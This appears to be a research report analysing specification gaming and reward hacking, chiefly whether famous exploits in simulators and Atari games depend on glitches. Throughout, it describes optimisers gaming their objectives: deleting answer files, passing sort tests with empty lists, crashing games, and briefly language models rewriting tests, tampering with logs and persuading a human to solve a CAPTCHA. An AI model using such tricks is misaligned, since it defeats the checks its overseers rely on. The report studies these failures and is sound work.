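Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the outcome the experimenter wanted, which helps explain why optimisers find these exploits so often. Among Cheney's robots, a galloping one needs patches of muscle in the right places, pulsing in the right order, while a vibrating one needs only a few cubes and a long time step. Endless running is another example. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, training never got past the second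 stage. The hiders could succeed by running away behind boxes, so neither team had any pressure to learn to use ramps.

But "simpler" depends on what the optimiser can already do. Box surfing took 270 million more games than the hiders' defence against ramps, and it appeared only after the seekers had mastered ramps and could no longer use them. The wall sensor is a clearer example. Gulcehre and colleagues trained a version of their agent without demonstrations for at least 10 billion steps on every task, and it never earned any reward, so it found neither the proper solution nor the bug. A search can find an exploit only if it is close to behaviour the search is already trying, and a weak optimiser can miss it completely.

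Finding no exploit is poor evidence that an environment is sound, and fixing one exploit doesn't rule out others. Lehman and colleagues describe a collaboration in which the computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the model had no rule against. The physicists added a rule, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

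Some repairs are broader. Raising the minimum size of Cheney's robots removed one way to get a long time step, but extra damping at the floor affects every robot that bounces on it. Sims's rule is broader still, because it limits the depth of any new overlap between bodies, whatever caused it. It also slows the simulation. A similar rule would probably have stopped the hiders from pushing ramps through walls, but not the seekers from surfing on boxes, because surfing doesn't require any bodies to overlap.

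## Bugs in video games and other programs

Physics engines produce errors because they approximate continuous motion. Video games also contain ordinary programming mistakes, some of which survive for decades because human players rarely enter the button sequences that trigger them. An optimiser sometimes finds these mistakes because it plays far more games than any person and much of its early play is close to random.

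### How a game becomes a training environment

To train an agent on an old console game, researchers run the game's original code in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. The agent receives the picture on the screen and sends back joystick movements and button presses. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous step, so researchers don't have to write an objective themselves.

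Emulated games are also very repeatable. Atari games, the usual choice, are deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always produce the same game. Researchers often add noise, for example by making the agent wait a random number of frames at the start or by using a "sticky" joystick that sometimes repeats the previous action. An emulator can also save and restore the complete state of a game, so a search can try many continuations from the same moment.

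When an agent gets a surprising score, the cause may be a bug in the game, a flaw in the emulator or in the software that connects it to the agent, or a rule that the designers intended but the researcher didn't know. These can look identical on video. Telling them apart takes a test on the original console, where flaws in the emulator or connecting software would not occur, or someone who knows the game's code.

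Most faults are useless to an agent. To exploit one, the agent has to find it during training, be able to trigger it again, and keep scoring afterwards. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff et al., 2019) describes a fault that fails the last condition. The agent's score in the game Asterix would climb to 1 million and then collapse to anywhere between 0 and 1 million. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but the emulator sent a reward of minus 1 million whenever the score reached 1 million, so a weaker agent could have scored higher. The paper reports the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

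*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports this rollover in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge as well. It also describes a flaw that stops an agent on its last life from moving on to the next level, which the original game allows. Neither flaw helps the agent or gets told as a funny story, so the published collections would miss faults like these.

### Q\*bert

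In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, avoiding enemies and changing each cube's colour by landing on it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used the Atari version and seven other games to test whether a very simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could compete with newer methods.

The player is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which together form a vector $\theta$. In each round the algorithm makes 798 copies of the network, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each, and lets every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the network towards the best 50:

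$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50} (\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}.$$

Here $i$ is a copy's place in the ranking and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The top copy gets about 8 percent of the total weight, and the fiftieth gets almost none. Because the weights depend only on rank, a copy that wins by a million points has the same influence as one that wins by ten. A single lucky game can't redirect the search very far, so an exploit can take over only by putting copies near the top round after round.

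Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained the algorithm on Q\*bert three times, each time for ten hours on 400 processors. The three final networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games. Early in training, none had averaged more than 8,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, the best previous result was around 24,000.

The highest average came from a bug. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms begin to blink, the game doesn't advance to the second level, and the agent collects points until time runs out. The limit was 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes of play at normal speed, and by then the score was close to 1 million. The 30 test games all used the same network but began slightly differently. The trick worked in only 8 of them, which was enough to produce the average of 263,242.

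Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an in-game bug but write that the game fails to advance "for a reason unknown to us". BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, as saying that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but Davis didn't know the Atari version's code. A flaw in the emulator is possible, though a bug in the game seems more likely.

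The near-million score also depended on how the training software counted points. Lehman and colleagues write that the game's own counter only goes up to 99,999 and that it rolled over many times. If the software had treated each rollover as a loss of 100,000 points, as the emulator did on a larger scale in Asterix, the exploit would have earned almost nothing in the long run. The software must somehow have carried the total forward.

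The same paper describes another way of playing Q\*bert. The agent stops trying to finish the level, waits at the edge until an enemy is next to it, and jumps off. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent keeps repeating this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the agent loses a life by jumping but earns enough points from the kill to gain an extra one. If so, every rule is working as designed, and the behavior resembles the CoastRunners boat circling a lagoon for points.

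But Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz, later called the loop a known bug and wrote that the game for some reason doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Watching the number of lives through one cycle could show which explanation is right, since it should fall and recover under the first and stay constant under the second. *Specification Gaming Examples* uses the first explanation. Until somebody checks, this is a poor case to cite as evidence for either ordinary rules or glitches.

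### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a much harder game for a learning agent. The player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) addressed this by recording one game that scored 71,500 points and starting the agent near the end of it. Once at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts from that point matched the recorded score, they moved the starting point a little earlier, repeating this until it reached the beginning of the game.

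The trained agent scored 74,500. It mostly followed the recording but picked up more diamonds. Nearly nine minutes into the game, it also used a key that had reappeared to continue by a different route. In notes published with the code, OpenAI described this as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator". In their paper, Salimans and Chen instead call it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about.

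The later explanation is probably right. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports that the key in the first room comes back periodically, which looks much more like a programmed timer than a fault. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* still describes a flaw in the emulator, but adds that it may be an intentional feature. The agent seems to have learned to use a feature of the game that its trainers didn't know about, so there is little reason to call its behavior specification gaming.

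A different agent, from *Go-Explore* (2019), found a real bug in the same game. Its algorithm keeps an archive of places it has reached, restores the emulator to one of them, and tries random actions from there. It groups similar-looking screens together and stores one route to each group, replacing that route when it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.

Each level ends in a treasure room full of gems worth 1,000 points each, and after a while the game moves on to the next level. A particular sequence of actions prevents this, so the player can stay in the room indefinitely while gems keep appearing. The bug was already called the "treasure room curse", but few people knew about it.

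Go-Explore completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. This would be expected from the archive's replacement rule, because each extra gem makes the stored route better by the algorithm's standard, and the next search can start from the improved route. The search does not have to trigger the bug again from scratch, because the emulator restores a game in which it has already happened.

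The Go-Explore team left the bug in the game and filtered out the routes that used it before training neural networks on the rest. The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points under noisy conditions. Filtering worked because the team could recognise the exploit, but it would not have removed a bug that nobody had noticed. Seven years after Go-Explore, Mhammedi and Cohan reported a previously undocumented bug in a "middle room" that gives an endless loop of rewards, even though the game is one of the most heavily studied in the field.

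A very high score isn't proof of a bug, though. A later version of Go-Explore, which used information about the player's position and the game's levels, averaged about 1.7 million points within the standard time limit, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million after the equivalent of 58 hours of continuous play. Only the time limit had kept the score lower, and they attribute the result to the quality of the agents.

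### Ice hockey and Sonic

Some exploits need to succeed only once, rather than earn points indefinitely. PlayFun, a program that Tom Murphy wrote to play Nintendo games, was about to lose at ice hockey when it triggered a bug that made an opposing player disappear. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, this forced a draw. The exploit required only that the game still accept the result with a player missing.

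The same program also did surprising things that didn't rely on a bug. It paused Tetris just before losing and left it paused forever, and in Bubble Bobble it died deliberately because the game would bring it back in a different place. Pausing and coming back to life are intended features of these games. A programmer could fix the hockey game by preventing players from vanishing, but fixing the behaviour in Tetris means changing the program's objective or removing the pause button.

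In OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest, an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog learned to slip through walls, which let it move further right and score more. Distance to the right is a reasonable measure of progress if the walls are solid. The exploit depends on two solid objects overlapping, as does the one in which hiders pushed a ramp out of the hide-and-seek arena.

### Faults in the connecting software

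Modern games often need more extra software than Atari games do, either to divide control of the characters or to decide whether the agent has completed a task. Dharna and colleagues collected several cases in which agents exploited this software.

One case comes from a research challenge built on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which separate agents each control one unit in a small battle and must learn to fight as a team. The designers at first rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units. But units of the Protoss race have shields that regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and then shot them down again. This is objective misspecification rather than a bug, because the shields worked as they should. Subtracting points whenever a shield recovered would have made the cycle worthless.

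The challenge's designers also tried training without these intermediate rewards. The rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the agents had learned to run out of the "field of control". The game's built-in AI then took over their units and played well enough to win. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

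Dharna and colleagues write that the agents ran off the battlefield after the team had patched the shield exploit. Foerster, whom they quote, says it happened in the first experiments without intermediate rewards. The two exploits may just reflect two training set-ups with different weaknesses, rather than the escalating contest that the first version suggests, in which agents defeat one repair after another. Running off the battlefield is also easy to find, since units that move at random will sometimes do it by accident.

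A Minecraft agent from OpenAI exploited a mismatch between the game and the agent's reward function. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The game doesn't count the item as crafted or let the player use it, but the reward function did count it. The agent therefore collected rewards for crafting tables it hadn't made and never got the real one it needed to make a pickaxe.

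A version of the agent trained further on the opening minutes of human games didn't have this problem. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that reliably makes real tools has a reason to ignore the phantom ones, because real tools lead to more valuable rewards later. The glitch can still earn a reward once, but it keeps the agent from earning the later ones.

In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent exploited a faulty test for success. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, but it achieved an unprecedented 40 percent success rate while staying on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster look like a randomly chosen other one, so often a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

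The hallucination is an intended rule of NetHack, so this wasn't a bug in the game. The test checked the neighbouring character's appearance, not its identity. Earlier algorithms had never found this loophole. The researchers thought theirs did because it explored better, helped by rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict what would happen next in the shooting game Doom, and then trained an agent inside those predictions instead of in the game. The agent found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and could even make a fireball disappear as it was forming. Doom has no rule that allows either, but the networks' predictions were wrong when the agent moved in ways that their training games hadn't covered.

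### Programs that crash

A bug can also crash a program, and the result then depends on how the experiment scores crashes. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student had evolved a neural network that used units with an exponential output to give the coordinates of its moves. A modest increase in an internal value could therefore produce a huge coordinate. An internal value of 14 becomes a coordinate of about 1.2 million.

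The network evolved to open with a move extremely far away, and it won many games. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If a move is 1.2 million squares from the centre along both axes, a program that stores every square in between needs to store about 1.4 trillion squares. At one byte per square, that is 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a student's computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would not have run out of memory.

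The distant moves appear to have been legal, since the board was infinite, though Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent". The bug was in the opponents' programs, and the same opening would crash the same opponent every time.

In a strategy-game experiment by Salge and colleagues (2008), several AIs evolved ways to crash the game. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the researchers' explanation that a genetic algorithm was more likely to "kill" AIs that lost a game. An AI could avoid a loss by crashing the game.

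Fixing the bug that causes the crash in Salge's experiment is more dependable than penalizing the AI responsible or replaying the game. In the meantime, researchers can keep crashed games out of the selection process until a person has looked at them. Counting a crash as a loss for the AI that caused it requires working out which AI that was. Blaming whichever program stopped would bring back the incentive in the tic-tac-toe tournament, where a program could win by making its opponent crash. Replaying the game wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a losing AI could keep crashing it to get another chance.

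## How many of the listed cases depend on a glitch

In the post that introduced the list, Krakovna wrote that specification gaming happens "when the objective is poorly specified". Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues described simulator bugs as another class of examples, but didn't say how large the class was. The archived copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is short enough to check by hand. Its newest entry dates from 2021.

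### The coding rule

A case depends on a glitch if the behaviour would no longer score well on the same objective in an environment that worked as its designers believed it did.

Sims's twitching swimmers clearly depended on a glitch, since twitching would not have moved them forward in water that behaved as Sims believed. The CoastRunners boat needed no glitch, because circling the lagoon scores higher than racing even when the game works correctly.

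The rule needs two clarifications. First, it concerns what the people who built the environment believed an action would do, not which behaviour they thought would score highest. OpenAI didn't expect the boat to circle, but the game's programmers meant the targets to reappear, so the case isn't a glitch. Without this restriction, nearly every entry would count as a glitch, because any researcher surprised by a result had believed something false.

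A case counts as a glitch if the behaviour required a bug, even if it also required a careless objective. An entry that covers several behaviours counts if at least one of them required a bug. Hide-and-seek counts under this rule because the hiders could not have pushed a ramp through a solid wall without one.

### The count

Applied to all 62 entries, the rule gives this result:

| Class | Entries | Number |
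|---|---|---|
| Glitch in physics or arithmetic | Feldt's aircraft; Sims's twitching swimmers; Sims's clapping jumpers; Cheney's soft robots; Code Bullet's sliding walker; the ceiling creature; hide-and-seek; superimposed carbon atoms; wall-walking in NERO; Wall Sensor Stack | 10 |
| Glitch in a video game | Q\*bert's near-million score; the treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge; the vanishing hockey player; Sonic slipping through walls | 4 |
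| Glitch in other software | Far-away moves in tic-tac-toe; crashing a strategy game; superweapons in Elite Dangerous; creatures that suffocated themselves | 4 |
| Disputed facts | Half Cheetah; baiting enemies in Q\*bert; the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge | 3 |
| Doubtful fit with the rule | The Doom agent in a learned world; planners that exploit learned models; the circuit with a disconnected gate; the oscillator that was a radio; the movable table; the disabled gripper | 6 |
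| Fault in the scoring program | Deleted target files; the flipped reward sign; image labels inferred from timing; Eurisko's false authorship | 4 |
| No glitch: a person or a trained model judged success | The goal-image classifier; reward models for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Private Eye; the robot hand in front of the camera | 6 |
| No glitch: other | The boat race; Lego flipping; tall creatures that fell over; pole-vaulting creatures; long legs; the circling bicycle; the vibrating soccer robot; the reversing line-follower; the backward Roomba; odd running gaits; the ball in the leg joint; the thrown pancake; Elevator Action; Road Runner; pausing Tetris; dying in Bubble Bobble; nudging the pinball table; kicking the football out of play; endless passing; Eurisko's fleets; cannibals; mushrooms; playing dead; the empty sorted list; CycleGAN's hidden images | 25 |

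The first three rows contain 18 clear glitches, or 29 percent of the list. Adding the nine disputed and doubtful entries brings the total to 27, or 44 percent. It is fair to say that many, but not most, of the listed cases depend on a glitch.

These classes are this report's own, because Krakovna's spreadsheet doesn't sort its entries by cause, and another reader could classify several entries differently. Taking every description at face value would add the cheetah and the key to the clear cases, for a total of 20, or 32 percent. Counting the four hide-and-seek exploits separately would leave the share at 29 percent (19 of 65), since two of the four are probably contact errors.

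There is little evidence for some of the clear cases. The superweapons entry quotes a report that "some form of networking issue" let computer-controlled ships in Elite Dangerous merge the properties of different weapons. That is a glitch, but the entry doesn't show that a program was optimising anything, so it may not be specification gaming. The only detail in the suffocation entry is that a programmer had to remove a strategy by which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves.

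The evidence for a glitch is stronger in the treasure room case. Atari Compendium's page for players, *MONTEZUMA'S REVENGE*, explains that the bug can be triggered by pushing against the right-hand side of the room until the music stops. The page credits a player with the trick, which suggests that the fault is in the game and not in the researchers' software.

The carbon-atom case is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Lehman and colleagues list it under misspecified fitness functions, because the physicists' energy model also supplied the score. But asking for low energy was sensible, and with a correct model, piling all the atoms onto one point would have scored very poorly.

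### Entries that could go either way

Of the three entries with disputed facts, the key is probably a feature of the game, and the cheetah's cartwheels would presumably still have been fast in a sounder simulator, though not nearly as fast. Whether the Q\*bert baiting depends on a bug is unsettled. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention finding "bugs" in one game, so they may have thought of both Q\*bert tricks as bugs, but their explanation of the baiting doesn't require one.

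The six doubtful entries raise a different problem. What happened is fairly clear, but it is unclear whether "glitch" is the word for it.

Two of them involve a learned model of the environment. The behaviour would fail if the model's predictions were right, so both entries satisfy the rule. But the prediction errors did not come from faulty code, and researchers who train such a model know that it will be wrong somewhere. One of the two entries, on planners that choose routes through the worst-modelled parts of the environment, also describes a general tendency instead of a single incident.

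Two more cases come from real electronics, with no simulator involved. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell two tones apart. It worked, but its performance dropped when Thompson disabled parts that seemed to do nothing because they had no connection to the main circuit. The circuit did what Thompson wanted, so it is debatable whether this was specification gaming.

The other circuit was supposed to generate a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second but instead amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Without those waves it would have had nothing to amplify, so it satisfies the rule. But the objective was also faulty. According to Dharna and colleagues, it rewarded a strong output even if the output was noise, and it sampled the signal for only two milliseconds.

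The movable table and the gripper are cases of incomplete construction. A simulated robot arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table, and it moved the table instead. In the other experiment, researchers disabled a gripper so that it couldn't open, and the arm learned to strike a box in a way that forced the fingers apart. The researchers presumably assumed that the table was fixed and that the gripper would stay shut. But a real table also moves when something pushes it hard enough, and a real gripper can be forced open, so the fault may lie in those assumptions rather than in the simulated physics.

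### Faults in the scoring program

Four entries don't fit the rule, because the rule keeps the objective fixed and in these cases it is unclear whether the objective was the formula the designer had in mind or the code that computed it.

One example is GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution. In one experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. The scoring formula was sensible, but the code didn't handle missing files.

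The flipped sign is an even plainer coding error. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people would like, with a penalty for straying too far from natural language. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent obscenities, which maximised the reward as the code computed it.

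The other two are less well documented. Eurisko, an early-1980s program that looked for useful concepts and rated their worth, found the highest-rated concepts and inserted its own name as their author. An image classifier reportedly worked out the right labels from where the pictures sat on a hard drive, which affected how long they took to load. The source for the classifier case is a comment on the website Hacker News.

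Counting these four as glitches raises the clear cases from 18 to 22 of the 62 entries, or 35 percent. Adding all the disputed and doubtful entries brings the total to 31, which is exactly half and one short of a majority.

GenProg's other entry does not belong in this group. Asked to repair a sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which passed because the test, though it ran correctly, checked only whether the output was in order. The six entries in which a person or a trained model judged success don't belong either, because the judge's opinion was the objective. For example, if a reward model wrongly gives a high reward for narrowly missing a spider in the game Hero, an agent can earn that reward without any glitch in the game.

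### Cases with neither a glitch nor a bad objective

Some of the remaining 31 entries are faults in the design of an experiment or in the rules of a simulated world, rather than badly written objectives.

In the mushroom experiment, simulated animals had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so neural networks evolved that ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. The software presented the items as programmed, and rewarding correct choices was reasonable. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

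The entry on playing dead partly depends on a mistake of this kind. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The inputs in the test environment never changed, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they encountered those inputs. Ofria then made the inputs match those of the normal environment. Some organisms still passed because they performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so a mutant that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. Because the organisms could pass the test even after the fix, the entry doesn't count as a glitch.

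It can be hard to tell a glitch from a rule that somebody chose. In an artificial-life simulation from 1994, staying alive required energy but giving birth did not, and one species took to mating and eating its young. The creatures that suffocated themselves also got energy they shouldn't have had. The table puts the two cases in different classes because births that require no energy look like a chosen rule, while a programmer treated the energy gain from suffocation as something to remove. With fuller accounts of both simulations, the two might belong in the same class.

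### Other collections

A later third-party copy, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries. It drops the mushrooms and the Roomba and adds nine cases, with dates up to 2023. Six of the nine involve language models, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening a user and Meta's Galactica inventing scientific papers. None of the nine is a clear glitch. The closest is a search for drug molecules that found unrealistic ones with good computed scores, which resembles the case of the carbon atoms. The share of clear glitches therefore falls to 18 out of 69, or 26 percent.

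This copy also has separate columns for the intended and the misspecified goal, which offer a partial check on the coding. For Cheney's soft robots, the intended goal is to maximise velocity and the misspecified one is to maximise velocity "in a physics simulator". The goals for Sims's swimmers and jumpers differ in the same way. Whoever filled in those columns found nothing else wrong with the objective. But the copy isn't always reliable. Its row on suffocation largely repeats the story of the cannibals, with "due to a bug" added at the end, and it describes the cheetah as gaining speed from the overflow, which reverses cause and effect.

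Lehman and colleagues tell six stories under "unintended debugging" and five under "misspecified fitness functions", but several stories contain more than one incident, and each group has about ten incidents in all. Seven of the ten in the first group count under the rule. The Q\*bert baiting and the gripper are left out as unsettled. TheVM-free robot arm case is also excluded, because the bug in its modified simulator disabled the arm's main motor and gave it nothing to exploit. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round so that its whole body turned, but evolution took five times as long as before. With the carbon atoms from the other group, the total is 8 out of 20.

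Dharna and colleagues put half of their twelve anecdotes about reward hacking under weaknesses in the environment, but they sort partly by how the researchers repaired the problem. They write that the StarCraft agents that handed control to the game's built-in AI would have gone under flawed rewards if the designers had penalised the handover instead of changing the boundary. Under the coding rule, which doesn't depend on the repair, only two of the twelve are clear glitches, the StarCraft handover and hide-and-seek. The other four anecdotes about the environment include the learned Doom world and the radio. In the remaining two, a simulated humanoid slid along on its hips after researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell, and GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a test meant to keep bots out of websites. The phantom crafting tables in Minecraft would be a third clear glitch,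 but that story is in the chapter on language models and other large general-purpose models.

| Collection | Cases counted | Clear glitches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | About 20 incidents in two groups | 8 | 40% |
| *Specification Gaming Examples*, entries to 2021 | 62 entries | 18 | 29% |
| *Goal Misgeneralisation*, entries to 2023 | 69 entries | 18 | 26% |
| Dharna and colleagues, 2026 | 12 anecdotes on reward hacking | 2 | 17% |

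The share of glitches falls from one collection to the next, but this doesn't show that simulators have improved, because the newer collections cover more language models, which often have no simulated world to exploit. The share also depends on the source of the stories. In the 62-entry list, 7 of the 14 entries from the 2018 paper are clear glitches (50 percent), compared with 11 of the other 48 (23 percent).

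None of these figures is a rate of occurrence. Lehman and colleagues thought that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select was "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This was an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and they suggested surveying practitioners to find out how often such surprises happen.

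## Whether exploiting a glitch shows a misspecified objective

Sims wanted creatures that swam fast and selected them for swimming fast. Whether the twitching swimmers show that he specified the wrong thing depends on what counts as the specification. A broad view includes everything that determines which behaviour scores well, so an error in the simulated water is an error in the specification, while a narrow view includes only the objective and treats the water as a separate problem. The cases that depend on a glitch, at least 29 percent of the archived list, are misspecified on the broad view but mostly not on the narrow one.

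### The broad view

Krakovna and colleagues take the broad view that exploiting a glitch does show a misspecified objective. Their example is Code Bullet's walker, which hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They admit that such cases can seem amusing but irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs. However, they argue that the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction", not the bug itself. In their view, the walker's task was misspecified because its designer made incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics.

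A designer who wants a figure to walk works with an abstraction, a simplified description that covers legs, ground and forward speed and leaves out details nobody expects to need. The physics engine stores positions, updates them at intervals and applies corrective forces to shapes that overlap. The abstraction predicts what the engine will do as long as the figure moves roughly like a person, but not once its legs overlap. The designer has no opinion about whether to reward overlapping legs, because legs can't overlap in the designer's picture of the task.

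Krakovna and colleagues add that designers rarely state such assumptions, and that most of them are details that never occurred to anyone. The more complex the task, the more of these details there are. This is a good argument for treating glitches and bad objectives together, since an oversight can cause either. In the Lego task, the designers overlooked the fact that a block's bottom face can be high up without the block being on top of anything. (In a comment on the forum copy of the DeepMind article, Krakovna explained that the agent got a fixed bonus once that face was more than three centimetres up, so there was no need to lift the block any higher.)

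*Goal Misgeneralisation*, the later copy of Krakovna's list, applies the broad view to each row, including those about simulator bugs. For Cheney's soft robots, it gives the intended goal as "Maximize velocity" and the misspecified goal as doing so "in a physics simulator". For Feldt's aircraft, the misspecified goal is to land with minimal "measured" forces, and only the word "measured" distinguishes it from the intended goal.

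"Maximize velocity" also appears in the row for Sims's tall creatures that fell over, but there it is the *misspecified* goal, and the intended goal was a shape with a fast form of locomotion. Falling over really does produce velocity, so Sims had asked for the wrong quantity. Velocity was what Cheney's team wanted, but their simulator gave robots velocity that no real robot would have had.

Adding the words "in a physics simulator" doesn't explain what went wrong, because every simulated robot maximises its velocity in a simulator, including the ones that gallop nicely. Cheney's team could not have avoided the exploit by wording the goal more carefully. It would be more useful to record the false assumption that the simulated floor would stop a robot from sinking into it and add no energy to the robot.

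### The narrow view

In ordinary engineering, a specification states what a program should do, and a bug is a failure to do it. Sims's water code had a bug in this sense. On the broad view, the code is part of the specification, so it is hard to say that the code failed to meet the specification.

Lehman and colleagues distinguish simulator faults from misspecified objectives. They class the twitching swimmers, Cheney's robots and Feldt's overflow as "unintended debugging" rather than "misspecified fitness functions". They draw a more positive lesson from the debugging cases, which is that an exploit can reveal a fault that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator and caused trouble later. Feldt's overflow also led to ideas about using evolution to test software, which helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

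Krakovna similarly distinguishes reward gaming, as in the boat race, from reward tampering, as in Q\*bert. The fault in Q\*bert was in the implementation, the code that runs. Thinking harder about the goal of a high score would never have revealed that the platforms could start blinking and yielding points.

The same distinction came up when the researcher John Wentworth commented on the DeepMind article. The article lists three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the environment, and preventing the agent from tampering with the reward. Wentworth asked why anyone would need to worry about the other two after solving the first. Krakovna replied that even a perfect reward function would have to be implemented on correct assumptions and protected from the agent. In Krakovna's terms, capturing the concept is part of designing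 a specification, and the other two challenges are part of implementing it. So a defender of the broad view also accepts the distinction that the narrow view relies on, and the disagreement is largely about terminology.

The terminology has also changed. In the 2020 article, reward tampering means changing the objective where it is stored, for example by altering a reward function on a computer or the preferences in a user's head. Simulator bugs belong to a separate category, mistaken assumptions. Q\*bert fits better in that category, since the agent never touched the code that turned the game's score into a reward.

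More recent authors usually give glitches a separate category. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) divide reward hacking into six categories and build a detector for each. They classify boats that circle for points as "specification gaming" and physics glitches as "exploitation patterns". Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking and simulator bugs as two different ways for a project to fail.

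| Source | Flawed objective | Glitch | Name for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Misspecified fitness function | Unintended debugging | None |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Reward misspecification | Failure of abstraction | Specification gaming |
| Shihab and colleagues | Specification gaming | Exploitation patterns | Reward hacking |
| Bista | Reward hacking | Simulator bug | None |
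| Dharna and colleagues | Flawed reward signal | Weakness in the environment | Reward hacking |

"Specification gaming" covers both faults in one row of the table and only a flawed objective in another, and the same is true of "reward hacking". Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about Sims's swimmers and still disagree about whether to call them reward hacking.

Shihab and colleagues' detectors show how hard it is to separate the two faults automatically. Their detector for specification gaming compares the reward with a separate measure of what the designer wanted. Their detector for glitches looks only for implausible scores. It flags any score above

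$$Q_3 + 3\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where the middle half of all scores lies between $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. If that range runs from 8,000 to 12,000, the limit is 24,000.

An extreme score is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The score of nearly a million in Q\*bert would stand out at once, but the hockey bug that turned a loss into a draw probably would not. The very high scores that a later version of Go-Explore earned through skilful play in Montezuma's Revenge might well look like the result of a glitch.

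Bista suggests a more direct check: try to reproduce the anomaly with a scripted policy, which follows fixed instructions and learns nothing. Bista recommends running several scripted policies before training begins, including one that does nothing and one that is known to be bad. If any of them gets physically impossible results, the environment is wrong. A script could also steer a boat around the lagoon in CoastRunners, but nothing impossible would happen, so that simulator would correctly pass the check.

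Even so, one of Bista's examples of a simulator bug can also be a wrong reward. A network simulator calculates throughput from the data users try to send instead of the data that arrives. If throughput is the reward, the same line of code makes both the simulator and the reward wrong.

Papers use "environment" inconsistently, as they do "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies exploits by what the model exploits, and its "environment-level" class includes rewriting software tests, interfering with logs and taking advantage of camera angles. Dharna and colleagues, by contrast, put the robot hand that hovered between a camera and an object under flawed rewards, because the reward came from a person's judgement of the video.

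### Changing the reward or repairing the environment

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments by how each is usually fixed. Fixing a flawed reward generally means changing what the agent is rewarded for, while fixing a flawed environment usually means removing bugs or enforcing limits that the designers had left unstated. The researchers call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment's limits together specify the task.

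Sorting cases by remedy is practical, since a researcher with a misbehaving agent mainly wants to know what to change. It is a less reliable guide to the cause, because many exploits have more than one remedy. To stop the hiders from running away forever, Baker and colleagues both built walls and penalised agents for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues say this case could easily have gone in their other group. The robot hand team added visual cues so that the people judging the videos could estimate depth, and changed neither the reward scheme nor the physics.

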